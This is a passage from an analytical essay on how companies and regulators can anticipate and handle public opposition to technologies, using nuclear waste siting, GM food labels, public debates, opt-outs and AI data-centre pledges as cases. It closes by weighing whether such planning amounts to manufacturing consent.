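Customers have also forced changes, usually by objecting to a particular feature. In May 2024 Microsoft announced Recall, which would save images of a computer's screen every few seconds so that its owner could search them with AI. Security researchers warned that a hacker who broke into the computer could read everything Recall had saved, including private messages. Microsoft had planned to turn Recall on by default, but within weeks it promised to leave the feature off unless a user chose it, and then postponed the launch.

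Like the Dutch government with its smart meters, Microsoft answered a specific objection by giving people a choice. It also added encryption and required users to prove their identity before they could see the saved images. But only the computer's owner had the choice, so someone who sent the owner a private message could not stop Recall from saving a picture of it. Microsoft released the revised version in April 2025, about ten months later than planned.

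## How firms and regulators can plan for opposition

Microsoft changed Recall only after security researchers publicly criticized it. If the company had consulted such critics before announcing the feature, it might have avoided most of the ten-month delay. Firms and regulators can often tell in advance that a technology will meet opposition. They can prepare by paying the people affected, letting them refuse the technology, labeling products, holding public debates, running trials or changing how they describe the technology. Each method has helped in some places and failed in others.

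### Paying people to accept a risk

Offering people money can make them less willing to accept a risk. In 1993 the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee asked 305 residents of Wolfenschiessen, a Swiss village, whether they would accept a nuclear waste site there, and 50.8% said yes. The economists then asked the same people to suppose that parliament would pay every resident a yearly sum, and support fell to 24.6%. The sums ranged from $2,175 to $6,525. People who refused got a higher offer, of up to $8,700, and only one accepted. In a second survey, of 206 people, support fell from 41.0% to 27.4%, according to Solving for Pattern's *Crowding-out* (2013).

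*The Cost of Price Incentives* (Frey and Oberholzer-Gee, 1997) explains that payment can crowd out a sense of civic duty. Suppose a resident thinks living near a nuclear waste site would be as bad as losing 8,000 francs a year, but values doing her share for the country at 10,000. She accepts the site without payment. If an offer of 5,000 francs makes her think of it as a sale instead of a duty, she no longer counts the 10,000, and she refuses because the payment is less than 8,000.

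Let *d* be the value a person puts on doing her duty, *k* the share of that value that remains once she is offered money, and *p* the payment. The offer makes her less willing to accept whenever *p* is smaller than (1 − *k*) × *d*. A large enough payment should still persuade her, but few people in the survey seem to have had a price below $8,700 a year.

Other explanations are possible. Some respondents may have taken a generous offer as a sign of serious danger, though few said so. Some may also have wanted to avoid looking greedy in front of an interviewer.

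A year later the villagers voted on a real offer and accepted it. Année Politique Suisse reports that the agreement promised the municipality of Wolfenschiessen 3.5 million francs a year for 40 years. That was equivalent to about 1,750 francs a year for each of its roughly 2,000 residents. *Swiss underground L/ILW repository at Wellenberg* reports that 63% voted yes, a larger share than had supported the site in the survey when no money was mentioned. The two results are not directly comparable, because the villagers had another year to hear the arguments. But a community that negotiates a payment for public purposes may see it differently from individuals who are offered money by an interviewer.

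The payment did not get the site built, because the canton of Nidwalden, which includes the village, controlled permits for underground construction. In June 1995, 52.5% of the canton's voters voted no. The canton's electricity company would have received free power worth about 3.5 million francs a year. Nidwalden had 28,000 eligible voters, according to Swissinfo, so this was worth only about 125 francs a year per voter, even if the company passed on all the savings. In 2002 the developers asked for permission to dig only a test gallery, which people thought had a better chance. Nuclear Engineering International reports that 57.5% of the canton's voters rejected it, while the village again voted in favour.

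A company that pays for consent has to work out who can refuse. A town that hosts a data centre may gain tax revenue, but the data centre can also raise electricity prices for customers many miles away. Those customers don't benefit from a new school in the town, and they can oppose the project through their votes for the state legislature.

The Swiss nuclear industry now describes its payments as voluntary and as recognition of a region's "contribution to a task for society as a whole", according to swissnuclear's *Settlements and compensation*. This wording might preserve people's sense of duty, but there is no evidence yet that it does.

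American politicians are testing another kind of compensation. In July 2026 the US Department of Energy named Utah, Tennessee, Oklahoma, Louisiana and Idaho as possible hosts for a new type of nuclear site (*Nuclear Lifecycle Innovation Campuses Contenders Announced*, 2026). All five had agreed to take nuclear waste from around the country in return for thousands of jobs and federal help with nuclear energy, according to the Associated Press's *Utah is a finalist for Energy Department nuclear campus, including waste storage* (2026). Portuondo (2026), in *Why some Republicans want to bring nuclear waste home*, reports that pairing waste with new nuclear projects is weakening political resistance to the waste.

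*DOE Advances Utah, Tennessee, and Oklahoma to Host-Agreement Talks* (Patel, 2026) reports that in December the department chose the three states to start drafting agreements. State leaders may find a new industry easier to defend to voters than a payment, because it gives the state something to be proud of. But those leaders volunteered their states, and the people who would live near the waste may still object, as voters in Nidwalden did.

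### Letting a community refuse

The United States had previously tried to impose a nuclear waste site. In 1986 the Department of Energy was considering Yucca Mountain in Nevada and sites in other states, including Texas and Washington. The next year Congress made Yucca Mountain the only candidate. Nevada's governor vetoed the project in 2002, but the law allowed Congress to override him. The Senate voted 60 to 39 to do so, according to Physics Today's *Senate Approves Yucca Mountain, but Nevada Continues to Fight* (2002).

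The US Department of Energy expected to apply for a licence for the Yucca Mountain nuclear waste site in December 2004 but did not apply until 2008. By 2009, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had agreed to hear 299 objections from 18 parties. President Obama stopped the project in 2010, according to the Nevada Legislative Counsel Bureau's *Timeline for the Yucca Mountain Project* (2018), and the site has never opened. In 2012, a federal commission recommended that the government seek a community's consent before choosing a site.

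The project faced other obstacles besides Nevada's lack of consent. A federal review board had worried in 2003 that heat and corrosion could damage the repository. Nevada was also lucky that Harry Reid, one of its senators and a determined opponent of the project, became Senate majority leader in 2007. But Nevada had to succeed only once, and a project that takes decades gives an unwilling state many chances to stop it.

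A 1987 Finnish law gave municipalities an absolute veto over nuclear sites. Eurajoki, on the west coast, already had a nuclear power station at Olkiluoto, but a municipal policy document ruled out burying the waste there. The council voted to keep that rule in 1993. Parliament then banned both exports and imports of nuclear waste, which meant that Finland had to bury its own waste and that the people of Eurajoki had less reason to fear receiving other countries' waste. In 1994, the council voted to delete the rule.

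*Compensation as Means for Local Acceptance* (Kojo, 2008) reconstructs what happened next from the minutes of 21 meetings. From January 1998, local politicions and company managers negotiated over what the municipality would get. The waste company, Posiva, lent the municipality €6.9 million for a new home for the elderly and rented the mansion that had housed the previous one. The municipality used the rent to repay the loan. In January 2000 the council approved the repository by 20 votes to 7.

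In October 2026 the Finnish government gave the repository an operating licence, the first in the world for a permanent store of used nuclear fuel. The repository will hold up to 6,500 tonnes of uranium in about 3,300 canisters. The process was slow even with consent. World Nuclear News' *Posiva given go-ahead to operate Finnish used fuel repository* (2026) reports that the regulator's review alone took more than four years, about two and a half years longer than planned, and Posiva still has not announced when it will start burying waste.

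Finland and the United States differ in more than their vetoes. Finns generally trust their government and its experts, and Eurajoki had lived with reactors for about twenty years. In the late 1980s, the power station's owner provided a third of the municipality's tax revenue. Councillors also heard that the company might put the repository a few hundred metres away, across the municipal boundary, where a neighbouring municipality would collect the tax. Officials in Nye County, Nevada, which contains Yucca Mountain, also came to support the repository there. As in Switzerland, the strongest opposition came from the wider area.

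The veto nevertheless changed what the company had to do. Kojo finds that the company moved from choosing a site systematically towards a more flexible approach that gave local acceptance more weight. Eurajoki could insist on being the only site in the application, and the company agreed. The Department of Energy had much less reason to offer Nevada anything, because Congress could overrule the state.

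### Labels

Food companies had long feared that labelling genetically modified (GM) food would make people think it was dangerous. Vermont was the only US state to enforce such labels, starting in July 2016. A weaker federal law replaced Vermont's within weeks, but the labels stayed on many packages for months. *Mandatory labels can improve attitudes toward genetically engineered food* (Kolodinsky and Lusk, 2018) used 7,871 survey responses to compare opinion in Vermont with opinion in the rest of the country, and estimated that the labels reduced opposition to GM food by 19%.

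Their method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in the rest of the country from the change in Vermont, so that anything affecting both places cancels out. The table shows average scores on a scale from 1 to 5, where higher scores mean more opposition or concern.

| Survey | Vermont | Rest of the country | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2014 | 3.74 | 3.19 | 0.55 |
| March 2015 | 3.78 | 3.34 | 0.44 |
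| March 2016 | 4.01 | 3.16 | 0.85 |
| *Labels appear, July 2016* | | | |
| November 2016 | 3.47 | 3.36 | 0.11 |
| March 2017 | 3.72 | 3.19 | 0.53 |

Averaged over all the surveys, the gap narrowed by 0.28 points, or about 7% of Vermont's earlier score. The 19% figure comes from a model that also allows for separate trends in each place. Opposition in Vermont had been rising before the labels appeared, so the model compares the actual result with a forecast in which opposition kept rising. The 19% refers to the average score, not the share of opponents who changed their minds.

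By March 2017 the gap had almost returned to its level of three years earlier. Opposition may have peaked in early 2016 for some temporary reason and then fallen regardless of the labels. The two groups also answered different questions. Vermonters said by phone whether they supported or opposed GM ingredients in food, while the other group said online how worried they were that GM food would harm their health. This difference matters because answers to the two questions may not move together.

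The study is therefore weak evidence that labels win people over for long, but better evidence that they do not frighten people, since no version of the analysis found that opposition grew. Kolodinsky and Lusk suggest that labels may give people a sense of control, though they did not test this. Labels may also not change what people buy. *GMO Food Labels Do Not Affect College Student Food Selection* found that even students who thought GM food was dangerous and noticed the label still chose it.

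European supermarkets changed their recipes to avoid labels, so shoppers never had a chance to get used to them. A company that labels its product needs retailers who will keep selling it.

A label can also hide the information it is supposed to disclose. American food companies may now meet the federal GMO labeling requirement with text, a symbol or a code that shoppers have to scan with a phone, according to *Signaling impacts of GMO labeling on fruit and vegetable demand*. If having control reassures people, a code that few of them scan will probably not reassure many. Similarly, a patient who learns that software read her X-ray gains little control unless she can also ask for a radiologist to check it.

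### Public debates

In the summer of 2003 the British government sponsored a national debate called "GM Nation?" on whether farmers should grow GM crops. Organisers and local groups held more than 600 meetings, and people returned about 37,000 questionnaires. More than half of respondents did not want GM crops grown in Britain under any circumstances. But respondents had chosen to take part, and many were committed opponents. A representative survey at about the same time found much less opposition and many more undecided people.

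The debate was not connected to any decision. The government had not said what result would lead it to refuse the crops, and under European law it could not simply ban an approved crop. In March 2004 it conditionally allowed farmers to grow one variety of GM maize. Opponents felt the government had ignored them, and supporters thought activists had captured the process. The debate may not have mattered much, because the developer, Bayer, gave up the maize within weeks and blamed the government's conditions.

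Britain had handled embryo research more successfully. In 1982, four years after the birth of the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), the government asked a committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock to recommend rules. The committee included doctors, lawyers and people with no medical training. In 1984 it recommended that scientists be allowed to study human embryos for up to 14 days after fertilisation, under licence from an independent authority, and that research beyond that point be a crime.

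The Warnock committee did not produce a consensus. Three of its members opposed all embryo research, and in 1985 the House of Commons voted 238–66 for a bill to ban it. The bill failed only because opponents used up the time available. Scientists and patients spent the next five years making their case, and in 1990 the Commons voted 364–193 to allow research under rules much like those Warnock had proposed.

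Warnock's committee answered a narrower question than GM Nation? did and proposed a limit that anyone could understand. It involved far fewer people, so its success did not come from wide participation. Warnock accepted that the 14-day limit was partly arbitrary, but its clarity reassured people who feared that one experiment would lead to another. Opponents also had a reason to argue their case in Parliament, which could have banned the research and very nearly did.

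The subjects also differed. Embryo research offered hope to couples who could not have children, while GM crops offered British shoppers almost nothing. A better-designed debate might not have saved the crops, especially since the supermarkets had already rejected them. Still, the comparison suggests that a government should decide what a debate can change before inviting people to it. A debate on "the future of AI" would probably repeat the mistakes of the GM Nation? debate. A committee would have a better chance of success if it had to recommend whether courts may use software in sentencing, and parliament then voted on the question.

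### Opt-outs and trials

The Dutch made smart meters acceptable by letting households refuse them, and hardly any households refused. AI companies have given users less choice. Paris observes that users are finding it difficult to turn AI off in email and search engines. People who look for a way to turn a feature off and can't find one are likely to feel reactance, even if the feature is useful.

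An opt-out is of little use if it is hard to find, if the next update cancels it, or if people who use it get worse service. For example, a bank could let any loan applicant have a person review the application instead of software. But if the review takes three months and the software decides in minutes, applicants who need a house will choose the software. The bank could avoid this by promising every applicant an answer within a week, whichever option they choose.

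A firm may be able to afford a genuine alternative for people who refuse AI, because so few do. Suppose a bank has a million customers, 2% of them want to deal with a person, and serving each of those costs an extra $50 a year. The opt-out costs $1 million, or $1 for every customer. The cost rises with the number who refuse, so the bank can also treat a rising cost as an early warning that many customers dislike the software.

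Opt-outs do not help people who object to what others do. A translator whose rates have fallen because others use AI can already refuse to use it, and a train passenger who objects to being filmed by someone's camera glasses can already choose not to wear them. They need rules that apply to everyone, such as a ban on recording in certain places.

Trials like Stockholm's can win support when people are unsure what a technology will do. A staged release is similar but does not always include a way to stop. Between February and November 2019, OpenAI released four successively larger versions of its language model GPT-2 so that researchers could look for misuse. This gave the public time to prepare but no say in whether OpenAI would release the largest version.

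A trial can make a quiet introduction harder, because people tend to resist a restriction more when it might still fail, and a trial makes that possibility obvious. But it also gives opponents a reason to wait for the results.

### Describing benefits instead of certainty

Companies could explain what AI is for, rather than telling people that they have to adopt it, as they often do. In experiments that the Technical University of Munich describes, stressing a policy's benefits to society made people less inclined to reject it, though people may be more suspicious of such claims when a company makes them.

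Research on trust also suggests that benefits matter. In an experiment with a representative sample of Americans, 744 people read newspaper excerpts about AI advances in language, medicine and personal relationships, and 747 read about other advances in the same fields. Brookings' *Why people mistrust AI advancements* reports that people trusted the AI advances much less. The difference was largest for relationships and smallest for medicine.

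People's understanding, emotions and view of the benefits together explained 90% of the difference for medicine, 64% for relationships and 46% for language. The main factor for language was fear, for medicine a lack of excitement, and for relationships the belief that AI would do society less good. A single national campaign promoting AI would therefore miss much of what bothers people.

These results do not show that better messages would raise trust, because the researchers did not test different descriptions of the benefits. One group read about ChatGPT and the other about how babies learn a language, so people's fondness for babies may also have affected the results. The same article calls for better communication but also predicts that adopting AI "won't be optional in the near future", which may not reassure readers who want a choice.

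Messages about a technology's benefits fail when the listener does not share in those benefits. A hospital can truthfully tell nurses that software will save them an hour of typing each day. If it then cuts an eighth of its nurses because an eight-hour shift now contains an hour less work, the nurses will distrust its next promise.

### What firms can do, and what AI companies promised in 2026

A firm can find out who could block a project before it spends much money on it. For a data centre, it can list every permit, grid connection, lease and tax agreement it needs, who controls each one, and when that person or body next faces an election. The list should extend beyond the host town, since voters in the canton of Nidwalden stopped a project that the host village wanted.

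A company can then budget for delay, which costs most near the end of construction. On a $2 billion data centre, a year's delay at that stage costs about $200 million at a 10% interest rate, before counting lost sales. Consultation pays when it reduces the expected cost of delay by more than the consultation itself costs. If an early consultation costs $20 million and lowers the chance of such a delay from 40% to 20%, it saves $40 million on average, twice what it cost. A company may also learn that it should build somewhere else. In October 2025 Microsoft dropped a planned data centre in Caledonia, Wisconsin, after residents objected, and lost far less than the owners of the finished nuclear plants at Zwentendorf and Shoreham.

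Several AI companies made general promises to communities in early 2026. In January Microsoft said it would pay electricity rates high enough to cover the cost of serving its data centres, return more water than it used, and not ask towns to lower its property taxes. In February Anthropic promised to pay for all the grid upgrades needed to connect its data centres, and to cover price increases its demand caused for other customers. In March several companies, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed a White House pledge to pay for the power and equipment their data centres required.

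It is too early to say whether the companies have kept these promises, and no public audit of them appears to exist. Some are easy to check; for example, anyone can find out from local records whether Microsoft has applied for a tax reduction. Promises about electricity are much harder to check, because utilities and state regulators set the rates, often in long proceedings, and many contracts between utilities and data centres are confidential. The White House pledge also carries no penalty for companies that break it.

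A company could keep its promise to pay its own way while households' bills still go up. Suppose two million homes each use 10 megawatt-hours of electricity a year, and new data centres raise the wholesale price by $3 per megawatt-hour. The data centres pay for all their own power and equipment, but each household pays $30 more a year, or $60 million in total. Anthropic's promise covers this effect in principle, but somebody has to estimate how much of a price increase its data centres caused, and the company and its critics may disagree about the estimate.

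The promises had not ended the opposition by November, when voters restricted data centres in nearly every local ballot measure on the subject. Voters may not have heard of the promises or may not have believed them. Some objected to noise or the loss of farmland, which cheaper electricity would not fix. Opposition might have been stronger without the promises.

Residents have more reason to trust a contract than a press release. A developer could sign an agreement with the town that limits noise, names an independent firm to measure it, and puts $10 million in an account that the town may draw on if the noise exceeds the limit. Such an agreement may not be enough to win approval, since the developer of Project Jarvis in Florida offered generous terms and still lost the planning vote, but it gives the town a remedy if the company breaks the agreement.

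### What regulators can do

Regulators can consult people while the decision is still open, unlike Austria's government, which held its debates on nuclear power seven years after approving the Zwentendorf plant. They could also pay for affected people to hire their own experts. Sweden gives municipalities money from its nuclear waste fund for information work. Finnish municipalities could veto the nuclear waste repository but had no such funding for their own studies, so the municipality of Eurajoki depended more on what the industry and the authorities said.

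Firms and regulators can also decide in advance what would end a trial, since people who have invested in a system will usually find reasons to continue. Suppose doctors miss five cancers in every 100, and a regulator lets a hospital test software in their place on the condition that the trial ends if the software misses more than eight in 100. If the trial includes only 100 cancers, software exactly as good as the doctors would still fail about 6% of the time by chance, and software that really misses ten in 100 would pass about 32% of the time. With 1,000 cancers, the worse software would pass only about 2% of the time. The regulator therefore has to specify the size of the trial as well as the limit. It also has to keep enough doctors in practice to take over if the software fails.

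Overriding local or state powers is the riskiest choice, though there is sometimes a good argument for it. The president of the Swiss waste agency complained that a canton with 28,000 voters could decide what happened to the whole country's nuclear waste. Everyone who had used nuclear electricity had helped to create that waste, and it had to go somewhere. If every canton refused, the waste would stay in temporary storage, which might be more dangerous than a permanent repository.

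Switzerland later abolished the cantonal veto, but voters could still demand a national referendum on a site, according to World Nuclear News' *Local voters in favour of new Swiss plant*. In another non-binding vote in 2011, nearly 80% of Nidwalden's voters opposed the repository. The waste agency chose a site elsewhere in the country in 2022. Switzerland moved the power to refuse a site from the canton to voters nationwide, which is easier to defend than abolishing that power.

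Even when an override is upheld in court, the project can still fail, as happened at Yucca Mountain and Shoreham. An override may also turn people into opponents who have no strong view of the technology but resent losing their say in it. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy. Companies could benefit from one set of rules, but if states lose in court, some people who relied on those laws may turn to powers they still have, such as zoning.

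A regulator can reduce this risk by asking who would suffer if the local objectors got their way. If a town refuses a data centre, the loss falls mostly on the town and the company can look elsewhere, so a national government has little reason to interfere. The case for overriding local objections is stronger when every possible site refuses something the country needs, and stronger still if the government first offers the community better terms.

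### Whether such planning manufactures consent

Critics can object that this advice teaches powerful organisations to get their way with less resistance. The American writer Walter Lippmann described the "manufacture of consent" in 1922, and Edward Herman and Noam Chomsky later used the phrase for the way news media build support for governments and companies. Sherry Arnstein, who studied urban planning, made a similar complaint about public participation in 1969. She ranked forms of participation on a ladder, with manipulation at the bottom and citizen control at the top. She put consultation in the middle because officials may hear people's views and still not act on them.

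The Eurajoki case gives this objection some support. A few leading politicians negotiated most of the deal, and researchers could not read the minutes until a court ruled on them in 2006. During the negotiations, the municipality dropped its argument that the repository would increase the risk to residents. Kojo considers this an important gain for the industry because the host community's argument would have influenced how everyone else discussed safety.

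The best test of genuine consent is whether "no" is a possible outcome. GM Nation? fails the test because no result could have made the government ban the crops. Eurajoki passes in law, since the council could have ended the project there in a single vote, and seven of its members tried to. The Dutch households, Stockholm's voters and the British parliament could all refuse too. An organisation that can be refused has to offer more than publicity.

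A right to refuse can be hard to use. A town that gets a third of its taxes from one company can vote against that company, but it risks a loss of revenue that a richer town would not face. Employees who are allowed to decline AI have little choice if their manager promotes only those who use it. Others may agree only because they think they can't stop it. The test should therefore include what happens to those who refuse.

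A refusal should also last for some time. The Swiss developers returned to Nidwalden with a smaller project seven years after losing, which seems reasonable. A company that returned every six months could eventually win just because its opponents were tired. A town could prevent this by setting a minimum period before anyone may apply again, unless the proposal has changed substantially.

The test applies only to decisions that someone puts to the people affected. A town may have a real choice about a data centre, and a patient may have one about who reads her X-ray, but nobody has asked either of them whether companies should build more powerful models.
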